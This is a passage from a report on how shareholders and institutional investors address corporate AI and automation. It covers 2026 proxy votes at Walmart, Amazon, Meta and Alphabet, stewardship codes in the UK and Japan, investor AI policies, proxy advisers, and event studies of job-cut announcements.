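Shareholders have rarely voted on automation itself. Cavé and colleagues found one proposal among their 23 that focused on what AI does to a company's workforce, and Glass Lewis mentions one on a printed ballot in 2026. In two related proposals from 2024, unions asked the truck-leasing company Ryder System and the waste company Republic Services to report on their climate strategies, including how automation would affect workers. The unions wanted companies in carbon-intensive industries to retrain people whose jobs were changing.

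In the 2024 proposal, a Teamsters fund asked the restaurant chain Chipotle to report on the principles it would use to address and measure the impact of AI and automation on its workforce. The board recommended voting against the proposal, which received between 10% and 20% support. Cavé and colleagues take the result as a fair sign of moderate interest among institutional investors, because no founder dominated the vote. General requests about AI received two to four times as much support at Netflix in the same season. Investors seem to have been more interested in how a company uses AI than in how AI affects its jobs, though the two companies also have different owners and businesses.

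Two years later, United for Respect put almost the same request to Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States. It asked for a report on how the company seeks to "address and measure the social implications on its workforce" of AI and automation. Its sister organisation, United for Respect Education Fund, argued the case in an exempt solicitation, a public letter that urges other shareholders to vote a certain way without asking for authority to vote on their behalf. The *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* estimates that Walmart's yearly spending on AI, automation and other technology rose from $5.7 billion to $16.5 billion in five years. It also presents a survey of Walmart employees, in which 54% reported staff cuts at their workplace after new technology arrived and 58% complained of less contact with human managers or colleagues. A campaign group is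 likely to hear most from dissatisfied workers, so these percentages may not hold for Walmart's employees in general.

According to the letter, Walmart's board said its existing disclosures were enough, and pointed to active oversight by directors and the appointment of technology executives to important committees. The campaigners replied that nobody outside the company could see what the board measured. They wanted job counts before and after automation, injury and turnover rates at highly automated sites compared with older ones, and results from retraining programmes. Those figures would help a director or shareholder judge whether automation was harming people. But the resolution called only for a report on principles, so Walmart could have fully complied without publishing any of those figures. The campaigners also told investors that they did not want to slow innovation.

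At the meeting in June 2026, Ava Williams, who works nights at a Walmart in Spokane, Washington, blamed AI-driven work targets for injuries, burnout and high turnover. She said workers were under pressure to skip steps such as checking for expired products (Carrier Management, 2026). If she is right, the targets also harm customers. The same article gives reasons for investors to be content. More than 60% of Walmart's stores receive goods from automated distribution centres, and its chief financial officer said such investments had helped reduce shipping costs, which had been falling by around 30% for several quarters.

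The proposal, which asked for more information about automation, received 4.95% of the votes, at most half the share at Chipotle. A separate request for a report on workplace health and safety received 6.63%. Shishir Mehrotra, one of the technology executives whom the board had cited as evidence of its oversight, won election with 99.49%. The same day, shareholders amended Walmart's charter to limit the personal liability of certain officers, as Delaware has allowed since 2022. The amendment makes it harder to sue some of the people who carry out automation.

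The third proposal about jobs, from United for Respect (2026), went further by asking Amazon to set up an advisory council on AI and automation, made up mainly of hourly warehouse and frontline workers. The council would review systems for hiring, scheduling, discipline, pay and dismissal, and make recommendations. Amazon's shares had fallen 5.6% in a day when it announced $200 billion of investment while cutting 16,000 office jobs, and the group cited this as a sign of concern about restructuring. Investors may instead have disliked the spending, since job cuts usually make a company look more profitable.

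Most investors had no chance to vote for the council, so Glass Lewis is wrong to cite the 0.001% of the vote it reports as evidence that investors hesitate to override a board. Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* describes the council as a floor proposal, which a shareholder raises at the meeting itself, presented by a warehouse worker, Joan Morris. It is not among the seven ballot items listed in Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026), so anyone who voted by returning Amazon's card could not vote for it. Amazon has about 10.8 billion shares, so 0.001% is at most about 108,000 of them, roughly the number that a few supporters at the meeting could vote. Westcott leaves the proposal out of her voting figures.

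Amazon also excluded a new proposal on responsible AI from its proxy card. SOC Investment Group, a union coalition, held a board committee responsible for this and other exclusions, and urged shareholders to vote against the directors on it. Westcott counts the campaign among several that did little to reduce support for directors.

### Votes where founders hold control

Founders' votes can also make support look lower than it is among other shareholders. At Meta and Alphabet, founders hold special shares with ten votes each. According to Glass Lewis, this gave them 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet in 2026, although they owned less than 20% of either company's economic value. A proposal they oppose will fail even if almost every other shareholder supports it.

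We can estimate outside support by dividing the reported percentage by the share of votes that founders do not hold. At Meta, founders hold 60.8% of the votes, which leaves 39.2% for outside shareholders. NLPC's proposal on training data received 10.2% of all votes, so outside support was 10.2 ÷ 39.2, or about 26%. This assumes that the founders voted against and that every shareholder voted. If only 80% of the outside votes were cast, the founders' share of the votes cast would rise to about 66%, and estimated outside support to 30%.

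| Request in 2026 | Reported support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Training data, Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Misinformation, Alphabet | 9.3% | 20% |
| Data centres and climate goals, Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Data centres and climate goals, Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Audit committee responsible for AI, Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

A similar data-centre request at Amazon, where every share has one vote, received 18.4% support. That was more than double the reported support at Meta or Alphabet, but support among outside shareholders was similar at all three companies.

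None of these AI proposals would have passed even if the founders had not voted. By contrast, proposals to give every share one vote received 26.5% of the vote at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet, or about two-thirds of outside votes at each company. Founder control therefore blocked a change to the voting system that most other shareholders wanted.

Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, gives its founder somewhat less power. In 2022 shareholders approved a special founder share that secured 40% of the votes for the chief executive, Tobi Lütke. If he votes against a proposal and everyone takes part, its supporters need 83% of the other votes (50 of the remaining 60 percentage points). SHARE, acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, asked Shopify to pledge to respect human rights and follow international standards when using AI. The board called this a "solution in search of a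 problem" and accused SHARE of sending the same template to companies regardless of what they did. Shareholders rejected the proposal in June 2026. SHARE had expected to lose because of Shopify's share structure, McLauchlan reports.

A family can have similar influence without special shares. The Walton family owns a little under half of Walmart, which says that just under 90% of its shares were voted. If the family held 45% of the shares and voted them all against the workforce report, about 10% of the other votes cast supported it. That would still be a clear defeat, but it is close to the bottom of the range at Chipotle.

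Outsiders have to estimate these figures because companies usually publish only the total vote. Some shareholders have asked for results broken down by class of share, and Westcott puts average support for these requests at 17.3%. A bill that Representative Sean Casten introduced in July 2026 would require US companies with more than one class of share to publish this breakdown.

### Why support fell

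Support has fallen, but less than Glass Lewis's averages suggest. Its 2024 average of 21.4% for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta is hard to reconcile with Cavé and colleagues' finding that only three AI proposals received more than 20% support that year, at Apple, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. Glass Lewis also includes proposals indirectly related to AI, so it probably counted popular ones that Cavé and colleagues left out. Some of the drop to 9.8% in 2025 may come from differences in which proposals Glass Lewis counted each year.

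The further drop to 7.6% in 2026 is due even more to the mix of proposals. Together, Glass Lewis and Westcott report ten results for AI proposals at the three companies. These average 7.6%, so they are very likely the ones behind the figure. Two of them hardly reflect investors' general view of AI: the Amazon worker council proposal, which wasn't on the proxy card, and Inspire Investing's request for a report on Alphabet's water use, which received 1.5%. Without these two, the average is 9.3%, only half a percentage point below 2025.

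Support for three repeated proposals changed little. Support for NLPC's request on training data went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta between 2025 and 2026 and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. Support for the data-centre proposal at Amazon fell by less than two percentage points. At Digital Realty, however, support for the report on water more than doubled from 10.4%.

*Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) notes that AI proposals drew the strongest support of any shareholder proposal at Apple in 2024 and 2025, but that none reached the ballot in 2026. Tulipshare, a British shareholder group, withdrew a proposal about AI and energy after Apple tried to exclude it on the grounds that it micromanaged the company. Average support across the market falls when a company with high support drops out, even if no investor has changed its mind.

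The earlier decline, after 2024, was larger and went well beyond AI. Average support for all environmental and social proposals fell from 15.5% in the first half of 2024 to 10.6% a year later, according to Mishra. At Amazon, GeekWire (2025) found that support for a report on plastic packaging dropped from 49% in 2022 to 13.5% in 2025, and that support for a proposal on warehouse working conditions halved from 44%. Hong, in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, found that support for AI proposals fell less than support for environmental and social proposals in general, except for a small number of AI proposals about the environment.

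Proxy advisers may have contributed to the general fall in support. By Westcott's count, ISS supported 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024, but only 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. In 2023 and early 2024, ISS and Glass Lewis had usually supported AI proposals. Glass Lewis backed 17 of the 20 that reached a vote, and ISS backed six of the seven for which Cavé and colleagues knew its advice. At Alphabet in 2026, ISS supported NLPC's training-data proposal and opposed the one on misinformation, yet their votes differed by only three percentage points. This is a single comparison, and the proposals covered different subjects, but it suggests that ISS's support alone could not have turned a 10% vote into a 40% one.

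Mishra partly attributes the fall in support to more proposals being too prescriptive. This fits requests about board structure, which investors tend to see as the directors' business. But such requests also drew some of the lowest support in 2024, when other AI proposals were doing well. More of these requests can lower the average, but they don't explain why support for requests for simple reports fell. Glass Lewis suggests a more specific objection at Alphabet, which is that audit committees already have too much to do.

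Better disclosure is another possible reason. Both advisers opposed a misinformation proposal at Microsoft in the 2023–24 period because they thought the company had already published enough. Large technology companies have received such requests for several years and can now point to policies and committees in reply. Disclosure is a weaker explanation at Walmart, where campaigners complained that the published material contained no measurements. Some investors may regard any policy as enough, and others may never have cared about the measurements.

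Political pressure is the hardest explanation to assess, because few fund managers would give it as their reason for a vote. Westcott cites pressure from federal and state officials against environmental and social investing, and Mishra mentions investors' fear of a politically motivated backlash. If fear were the main cause, we might expect AI proposals from conservatives to do better than similar ones from the left. NLPC's proposal received the most support at Alphabet, but it also had ISS's backing, and Mishra found that conservative proposals on environmental and social matters averaged only about 1.6%. Whatever its cause, the broad retreat from social proposals after 2024 was probably the main reason for the first fall in support for AI proposals. Changes in which proposals reached the ballot account for most of the second fall.

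### What companies did in response

Three companies settled before a vote in 2024. The AFL-CIO withdrew its proposals at Disney and Comcast after both promised to disclose more about their use of AI. SHARE withdrew its proposal at UnitedHealth after the company promised a report on its AI guidelines. Cavé and colleagues think the companies may have expected strong support for the proposals, given how similar ones did at Apple and Netflix, and preferred to make commitments.

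SHARE announced the agreement in March 2024, and UnitedHealth followed through in May by publishing a sustainability report with a section on the responsible use of AI and machine learning. According to Cavé and colleagues, the section covered how UnitedHealth used AI, who was in charge of it, its principles, and an independent assessment of its programme for responsible use. They mention no denial rates or error rates. The assessment might have led the company to fix something, but it might also have been under way before SHARE filed its proposal. Neither UnitedHealth nor SHARE has publicly credited the proposal with a change to any model.

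Disney and Comcast made narrower promises, and the withdrawals did not commit either company to any limits on its use of AI. More disclosure might tell writers and performers how a studio uses AI, and they could then press for limits through their unions.

There is no public evidence that any AI proposal since 2023 has led a company to delay, change or withdraw a system. McLauchlan similarly judges that few proposals on responsible AI have resulted in meaningful action. Companies may have made changes quietly after private talks, and filers who promised confidentiality could not have disclosed them. But most filers did not ask companies to change their systems. Netflix and Walmart, for example, could have granted the requests in full and kept using every AI system as before.

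Filers may now find it harder to win even disclosure. By Mishra's count, shareholders withdrew 132 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2025 (27% of those filed) and 54 in the first half of 2026 (20%). Mishra suspects that companies negotiate less when they expect a weak vote. Westcott, who counted more proposals, puts withdrawals at about a quarter in both years and reports that some filers found companies more willing to talk. Either way, a company that expects 5% support has much less reason to offer a report than one that saw a proposal at Netflix receive 43%.

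## What large investors ask of companies through stewardship

Large fund managers seldom file shareholder proposals about AI. They vote on proposals filed by others and hold private talks, which investors call engagement, with directors and executives. A company that expects to win a vote easily may still find it awkward to refuse a meeting with a manager that holds 5% of its shares. Little about these talks becomes public, so most of the evidence comes from the codes investors sign, the policies they publish and their accounts of their own work.

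### Signing a stewardship code

A stewardship code is a set of principles, usually voluntary, on how institutional investors should carry out stewardship and report on it. The UK has had one since 2010, and it belongs to the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which also sets British accounting and auditing standards. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet* lists three groups that can sign: asset owners such as pension schemes, the asset managers who invest for them, and service providers such as proxy advisers. LexisNexis' *FRC announces final UK Stewardship Code 2020 signatories ahead of 2026 transition* counts 291 signatories to the previous version, with £57.3 trillion under management. Of these, 197 were asset managers.

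Every four years, signatories submit a report on their policies, staff and conflicts of interest. They also submit a yearly report on what they did and the results. The investor's governing body must approve both. FRC staff then assess them, and an investor that passes goes on a public list and must publish its reports.

The FRC judges how well investors explain their stewardship, but investors choose their own priorities. A manager that owns shares in the hypothetical insurer could report on its climate talks with an oil company, never ask anyone about AI, and still pass the FRC's assessment. Some investors don't have to report on engagement at all. According to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026*, a short guide to the new version of the Code, an investor doesn't normally have to cover an activity that involves 10% or less of its assets.

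An investor that does nothing risks losing its place on the signatory list, but the FRC can't fine it under the code. Being listed has some commercial value. The FRC's *Feedback statement* (2025) on the latest revision reports that several respondents called signatory status commercially sensitive and asked for time to adjust. The FRC agreed to make 2026 a transition year, when existing signatories keep their place as long as they submit a report. It will contact those whose reports would otherwise have failed.

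### A narrower definition of stewardship

The FRC's *The UK Stewardship Code 2020* (2020) defined stewardship as looking after capital to produce lasting value for clients and "sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The definition in the FRC's *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025) mentions only long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries. A supporting sentence adds that investors should have "regard to the economy, the environment and society", on which beneficiaries' interests depend.

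The FRC explains that some people had read the old wording as a separate goal that every signatory had to show it had met. It took the new wording from section 172 of the Companies Act, at respondents' suggestion. British investors who sign the code are therefore in much the same position as British directors. These investors consider wider interests as part of serving the people whose money they manage.

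Suppose the insurer's model wrongly denies care, but no court or regulator ever makes the company pay. A fund manager could once have cited the 2020 definition to argue that harm to patients was reason enough to object. Now the manager needs to link that harm to its clients' interests, which it could still do, since a pension fund's members also need health insurance. The change may matter little in practice, because the FRC never removed anyone's freedom to choose other priorities, but it gives a manager that would rather not raise the subject a better excuse.

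The FRC also cut the principles for investors from 12 to six. Signatories used to report separately on engagement, collaboration with other investors, and escalation, which means applying more pressure when talks fail. They now report on all three mainly under one principle. The FRC argues that collaboration and escalation are ways to achieve results rather than goals in themselves, though some respondents feared that investors would take them less seriously. In Actuarial Post's *The Stewardship Code 2026 and what it means for signatories*, a consultant at Hymans Robertson, a pensions advice firm, warns that clients may no longer be able to treat signatory status as a sign of a manager's ability. Portfolio Adviser's *FRC updates Stewardship Code and adopts amended definition* reports similar worries that the new code sets a lower standard than the 2020 version.

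The 2026 code doesn't mention AI or automation. Like the 2020 code, it lists "workforce interests" among the matters signatories should consider, and it requires them to disclose the technology they use for stewardship. The FRC's draft *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Guidance* (2025) gives AI as an example of a market-wide risk, which investors can't avoid by diversifying. It also suggests that signatories explain whether they use AI tools in their stewardship. The guidance is optional, and the FRC (2025) amended it after comments before publishing the final version in October 2025.

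### Japan and the international principles

Japan's code is also voluntary. The Financial Services Agency, the financial regulator, runs it on a "comply or explain" basis, so an investor can reject a principle if it gives a sufficient reason. The agency's *Finalisation of Japan’s Stewardship Code (Third revision)* (2025) describes a simpler admission process than the British one. Investors publish their acceptance of the code and notify the agency, which adds them to its list. The agency's *Stewardship Code* (2026) lists 350 institutions that had signed by the end of 2025.

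The 2025 revision of the Stewardship Code encourages investors to approach companies together. Net Zero Investor's *Stronger together* reports that joint engagement changed from something to do "as necessary" to an "important option", after years in which unclear rules had made investors cautious. Under the revision, investors should also be more open about how many shares they hold when a company asks. The Financial Services Agency's *Revision of the Stewardship Code* (2025) includes a warning from respondents that investors should not use their combined holdings to be aggressive or to pursue short-term profit. The agency's account of the revision does not mention AI.

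GPIF, Japan's government pension fund, also does not include AI among its three priorities. These are attention to capital costs and share prices, better sustainability disclosure, and stronger governance, according to Eco-Business' *Japan pension fund GPIF urges stronger stewardship to boost long-term returns*. Attention to capital costs and share prices could even encourage a company to automate faster.

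The International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN), an investor-led membership body, publishes stewardship principles for use across borders. *The ICGN Global Stewardship Principles* (Dallas, 2020) reports that 48 investor members, with $17 trillion under management, had endorsed the seven principles by July 2020. No regulator enforces them. ICGN has also published a separate guide for investors who want to raise AI with companies. The guide, *Artificial Intelligence* (Neervoort and Rang, 2024), uses a definition of AI that covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The insurer's claims model would easily meet this definition, even if the insurer called it ordinary software.

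### What investors' AI policies demand

Some investors have published much more specific demands than anything in the codes. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), by Majority Action, an advocacy group that wants investors to do more about AI, quotes several of them. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Legal & General (L&G) is a large British asset manager, and Railpen invests the pensions of British railway workers.

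| Investor | Main expectations on AI | When it may vote against a director |
|---|---|---|
| NBIM, 2023 | People can understand a system's accuracy and reliability; independent checks and regular audits; effective human oversight; redress for people affected | Published as expectations, separately from its voting policy |
| L&G, 2023 | A named director or committee answers for AI; yearly board training; customers know when a service uses AI and can seek redress | Published as expectations, separately from its voting policy |
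| Railpen, 2025 policy | Board accountability, risk management and transparency, in proportion to the likely effects | Evidence of "egregious social impact" together with inadequate governance |
| San Francisco Employees' Retirement System, 2025 | Disclosure of the board's role; directors who keep up with the subject; an ethical framework | Poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders |
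| Vermont Pension Investment Commission, 2025 | Disclosure of the board's role, including how it deals with bias and fairness | Poor oversight has materially affected shareholders |

Railpen is the only one of the three funds with a voting rule that could apply to an insurer that profits from wrongful denials. San Francisco and Vermont wait until shareholders have lost money, so they would have no reason to act while the denials cost the company nothing. Even if a regulator imposed an $80 million penalty, both funds would have to decide whether it was material for a large insurer. Under its policy, San Francisco will generally not base its votes on how a company oversees AI unless there has been a material incident, so the patients will have gone without care by the time it votes.

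Railpen also names job losses among the harms AI can cause, along with discrimination, misinformation, lost privacy and higher emissions. It doesn't oppose all job cuts, and a company that dismissed half its claims reviewers under careful supervision would probably not face a protest vote. Railpen promises only to consider voting against a director, and only if the company fails on both counts. But the policy says Railpen will consider supporting shareholder proposals about AI's effects on the workforce, the kind that drew so few votes at Walmart.

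NBIM's expectations come closest to covering the information a director would need. If the claims model's accuracy were clear to outsiders and independently verified, the insurer could hardly avoid measuring how often it wrongly refused care. However, Majority Action notes that NBIM and L&G both put most of the burden on companies that make or own AI systems. An insurer that rents its model could argue that the vendor is responsible for meeting these expectations. Both investors also expect more of companies that use AI in riskier ways, which would weaken that argument.

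The trade body for British pension funds includes similar material in its voting guidelines. Professional Pensions' *PLSA updates stewardship and voting guidelines to reflect changing environment* lists AI as one of four main changes for 2025. EOS, the stewardship arm of the asset manager Federated Hermes (2025), expects companies to disclose what they use algorithms for, explain how the algorithms work, give users a choice and remove unintended bias.

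The largest American investors have said much less about AI. In February 2026 Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. The San Francisco and Vermont pension funds, which do mention it, are smaller. Majority Action attributes the difference from Europe partly to law, since European investors have more room to treat social harm as part of their duty to clients, and the EU's AI Act has made AI governance a matter of compliance. State laws in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois could have a similar effect.

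A more recent count looks better. Sodali, a consultancy that advises companies on dealing with shareholders, published *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026) in August. It found that 26 of 65 major investment managers had set out explicit expectations on AI in voting guidelines or position papers, and another 15 described AI engagement in their reports. The other 24, more than a third, did neither. Sodali's summary doesn't give the number of American managers among the 26, and it counts position papers as well as voting policies, so its figures neither contradict Majority Action's nor establish that any of the 25 largest US managers has changed its policy since February.

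Sodali's managers mostly want directors with relevant skills, a board-approved AI policy, AI included in the company's strategy and risk management, and disclosure that connects all of these. A company can meet these requests without reporting an error rate or keeping any extra reviewers. Many companies do not yet meet them. Among the 30 largest companies listed in London, Sodali found that 13 mentioned AI training for the board and only four discussed whether directors had relevant skills. About six in ten indicated that they had an AI policy, but few gave enough detail for an investor to judge it.

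Investors do raise the subject of jobs in private. Between October and December 2025, the accounting firm EY interviewed stewardship leaders at institutions managing $55 trillion for *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*. Among them, 53% were concerned about AI's effect on the workforce, particularly that companies would automate entry-level work and later run short of experienced people to promote. This concern could lead an investor to question the insurer's plan to replace 60 of its 100 reviewers, since nobody would be learning to judge difficult claims, but it would give the investor no reason to object on behalf of the 60. Some also asked whether employees had a way to raise concerns about AI, and having one might help reveal wrongful denials.

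The same investors wanted to know about the returns on AI spending and how companies were measuring progress, although most did not expect quick profits. An executive who meets them may therefore get questions about both the safety of an AI project and its financial return, and the return is usually easier to measure.

### From the first letter to a vote

In 2025 CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, spoke about AI with executives at 18 public companies, which it chose from industries that employ a lot of people, such as retail, restaurants and healthcare. These businesses use AI more than they build it, and hardly any of them have faced a shareholder vote on it. According to Majority Action, CalSTRS mainly wanted to understand how AI was affecting their workforces. Majority Action reports no change at any of the 18.

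Gathering information may be a sensible first step, because an investor that doesn't know how a company uses AI can't ask for anything precise. But engagement can also end there. The FRC's draft guidance counts a better understanding of managers' decisions as an outcome, so a British signatory could report such talks as complete. Connecticut's state pension funds are at a similar stage, having begun to ask companies about a "Just AI Transition", meaning how AI is used in different sectors and how it affects jobs.

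One Federated Hermes team, which invests in small and medium-sized companies, concentrates on makers of application software. It reasons that these firms decide how AI reaches other businesses when they design screens, safeguards and data rules. It also finds that smaller companies give investors better access to managers. If a vendor sold the same claims model to ten insurers, an investor who persuaded the vendor to add a compulsory check by a doctor could change practice at all ten, though the insurers might still turn the check off or buy from someone else.

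Investors can also work together. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI has been talking to the world's largest technology companies since 2022. Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common Asset Management and Candriam lead it, and most members are European managers. Since 2024 it has asked companies to:

1. publish ethical principles for developing, using or buying AI;
2. set up strong oversight of AI, from development through to use;
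3. show which tools and programmes put the principles into practice, including in individual products;
4. assess AI's effects on human rights, especially in high-risk uses.

The third and fourth requests are harder to meet with a general statement than most requests in shareholder proposals, because a company has to show what it has done about a particular product. But the company could assess the risks to people's rights, publish the assessment and release the product anyway.

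When a company refuses a request, the investor must decide whether to escalate. Suppose a pension fund owns 0.5% of the hypothetical insurer and asks the insurer's managers to have doctors recheck a random sample of denials, and they refuse. The fund could write to the chair of the board or join other investors who together own 8%. It could also vote against the director responsible for claims oversight or file a shareholder proposal. The FRC's draft guidance also lists going to regulators and policymakers, and selling the shares.

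Most of these steps work by embarrassing the company, since a director who wins with 90% of the vote instead of 98% keeps the seat. Selling ends the fund's influence and passes the shares to someone who may care less. Talking to the regulator could be the most effective step if the insurer is profiting from the denials, because an investigation would make them cost the company money, and every other shareholder would notice. The investigation would also lower the value of the fund's own shares, at least for a while.

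### Whether engagement works

The best-known evidence predates the current wave of AI. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examined 2,152 engagements on environmental, social and governance issues between one large asset manager and 613 US companies from 1999 to 2009. The manager judged 18% of them successful by its own criteria. In the year after the first contact, the companies' shares outperformed those of comparable companies by an average of 2.3%. The average was 7.1% after successful engagements, with no reliable difference after unsuccessful ones. On environmental and social issues, investors succeeded more often when they worked together.

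If CalSTRS asked all 18 of its companies for a change and had the same success rate, it could expect about three to agree. Private talks also cost far less than a lawsuit. But the study can't establish whether engagement caused the gains, because the manager chose which companies to approach, and a company that is already improving may find it easier to say yes. One manager's results also may not apply to others, particularly index funds that hold thousands of companies and can't threaten to sell.

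As with shareholder proposals, an engagement that succeeds in ending a harmful but profitable practice can lower the company's share price and so look like a failure. Investors who judge their stewardship by returns would then avoid similar engagements.

Engagement has led to verifiable changes at companies. UnitedHealth revised parts of its executive pay after talks with holders of about half its shares. Investors are familiar with pay, know what they want, and vote on it every year. They have no equivalent yearly vote on AI, and few have said what a company must do to satisfy them on the subject.

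### Why large investors rarely push hard

An asset manager that pushes a company to change pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a manager's clients own 5% of the insurer, and the insurer drops the version of its plan that would cost shareholders $6 million on average. The clients gain $300,000. If the manager charges them 0.1% of their assets a year, it earns an extra $300 a year, which could be less than the cost of an analyst's first morning of reading. The other 95% of the benefit goes to shareholders who did nothing, including clients of rival funds.

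This is the free-rider problem, and it gets worse when the plan is profitable, because clients then gain nothing as owners of the insurer if a manager challenges it. To justify engaging, the manager would have to believe that the plan hurts clients elsewhere, for example through their other investments. Some managers engage anyway because big pension funds ask about stewardship before giving them money to manage. But a manager can often satisfy these clients with a list of meetings, and may have little reason to find out whether a model became safer.

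Staff time is also short. A manager with 50 stewardship specialists, each working 200 days a year, and shares in 10,000 companies would have one working day a year for each company to cover pay, directors, climate, accounts and AI. Managers therefore concentrate on their largest holdings and on questions they can ask any company, such as which committee oversees AI. Checking whether a claims model wrongly denies care takes expertise that most of these teams lack and data that the company has no duty to give them.

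American asset managers face legal and political risks too. Majority Action cites narrower interpretations of fiduciary duty and intense scrutiny of investors who consider environmental and social issues. Disclosure rules add to the problem, because an investor with more than 5% of a listed company can use a short disclosure form only if it isn't trying to influence control. In February 2025, SEC staff issued guidance that a manager could lose access to the short form by pressing for specific changes, for example by making its support for directors depend on them. BlackRock and Vanguard, the two largest managers, briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

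A large manager can still explain its views and ask how the insurer tests its model. Threatening to vote against a director unless the tests improve is risky, but it is also most likely to work. Smaller pension funds, with stakes well under 5%, can make that threat freely, though the insurer has less reason to fear it.

Many institutions also want AI to succeed commercially. Majority Action cites a survey by the asset manager Nuveen in which 96% of 800 institutional investors said they were actively investing in AI-related opportunities. An investor that owns stakes in chip makers and data centres as well as an insurer has a financial interest in the insurer buying more AI. It can still ask the insurer for safeguards, but it is less likely to ask it to delay or drop a project.

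### Proxy advisers and votes by software

Few institutions have the staff to study every item on every company's ballot, so many buy research from ISS or Glass Lewis. The two firms' standard policies have given smaller investors a ready-made position on AI. San Francisco's rule about material harm to shareholders, for instance, follows the wording of Glass Lewis's 2025 guidelines almost exactly.

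Critics on the American right accuse the proxy advisers of using a combined market share of about 90% to promote social causes at shareholders' expense. In November 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, began investigating how the two firms advise clients on climate and social proposals. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the commission, the SEC and the Department of Labor to curb proxy advisers' influence. Several Republican state attorneys general have also taken action. The order does not ban advice on AI, but an adviser that recommends votes against directors over social harm now takes a bigger political risk. ISS had sharply cut its support for environmental and social proposals before the order.

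In January 2026 the banks JPMorgan and Wells Fargo announced that they would stop using proxy advisers. Majority Action says the banks' own AI systems will make voting decisions instead. That month Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, suggested that managers could use AI agents to write voting recommendations and cast votes.

EY's interviews suggest that most institutions are more cautious. None of the investors it spoke to in late 2025 was using AI to decide votes, and a few said that in trials the software did not always interpret and apply their policies consistently. Many used AI to combine data and summarise research, and some were speeding up development of voting tools because of the pressure on proxy advisers. Both accounts can be true if the banks' systems were introduced after the interviews, or if people still approve what the software recommends.

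These tools could help a small pension fund that can't afford its own analysts. The fund might write a policy like Railpen's and have software apply it to thousands of companies, instead of having to accept an adviser's standard view. The software could also read every company's disclosures on AI, which a team with one day per company can't do.

The risks are much the same as at the insurer. Majority Action lists invented facts, hidden biases and confusion over who is responsible when a client or company asks for an explanation. If a manager casts 100,000 votes a year and its software misapplies the policy in 1% of them, 1,000 votes will be wrong, and perhaps nobody will check. A system trained on past votes could also learn to reject AI proposals whatever they say, because investors rejected nearly every one in 2025 and 2026. It may miss harm outside the company if most of its data concerns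 the company's own finances.

Asset managers could reduce these risks with measures they already recommend to companies. Majority Action suggests auditing the voting software for errors and bias, and disclosing which votes the software decides and which it only recommends. Amundi, one of the leaders of the ethical AI coalition, has published an AI policy for its own business. A client could also ask its manager to have people recheck a random sample of votes.

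Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its standard voting policy after the 2026 season and to use AI to help clients build their own. Funds that care about automation will be able to write stricter rules than the one San Francisco adopted, but funds that overlook AI could end up without a rule on it.

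## How shareholders push companies to automate

Investors can influence how much a company automates without ever raising AI with it. They may bid up the shares of companies that cut staff, or approve executive pay that rewards lower costs. Some support activist funds that want a company run more cheaply. Many investors also ask companies directly when their spending on AI will pay off.

### Why share prices matter to managers

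Executives who own shares in their company lose money when the share price falls, even though the company itself loses no cash. A low price also attracts takeover bids and gives directors a reason to look for a new chief executive. If investors reliably paid more for companies that replaced staff with AI, managers would be tempted to do it even when they doubted it would save money.

Economists look for such rewards with event studies, which estimate how much of a share's movement came from a particular announcement. Suppose the hypothetical insurer announces that software will replace a third of its staff. Researchers first measure how its shares moved with the market over an earlier period. They then calculate

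excess return = R − (α + βM)

where R is the return on the share, M is the return on the market, and α and β come from the earlier period. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the shares usually rose 1.2% when the market rose 1%. The market gains 1% over the three days around the announcement, so the researchers expect the insurer's shares to gain 1.2%. If they gain 3.2%, the excess return is 2%. Other news from those days could explain a single result, so researchers take the average over many announcements.

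Farber and Hallock (2008), in *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, applied this method to 4,273 announcements of job cuts by large US companies between 1970 and 1999. Over the three days centred on the announcement, the shares lost 0.3% on average. The average loss was 0.6% in the 1970s, 0.2% in the 1980s and 0.06% in the 1990s, when it was too small to distinguish from zero. So investors stopped punishing job cuts but did not start to reward them. Over the period, companies increasingly cited efficiency rather than falling sales as the reason for job cuts, but this shift explained almost none of the change in how share prices reacted.

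*Short-term pain for long-term gain?* (2024) pooled 905 estimates of how job cuts relate to companies' financial results. It found little long-term gain, and markets reacted worse when a company cut jobs in response to decline. It also cites Jeffrey Pfeffer, a Stanford professor, who thought the technology industry's mass layoffs of 2022–23 came from companies imitating each other rather than from financial need.

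An event study detects only the effect of news, so it misses any rise in a company's share price that happened before an announcement because investors already expected the company to replace workers. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated how much of each company's workforce did tasks that generative AI could affect. They tracked a portfolio that bought shares in companies with a lot of such work and bet against companies with little. It earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT came out. The companies' later profits and demand for labour were consistent with AI taking over some of their workers' tasks.

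Investors were therefore paying for labour savings before most companies had announced any. When a company's share price already includes those savings, its chief executive has to deliver them or disappoint shareholders. An event study would miss this pressure because the share price would move only slightly when the layoffs came.

### Block's bet on a smaller workforce

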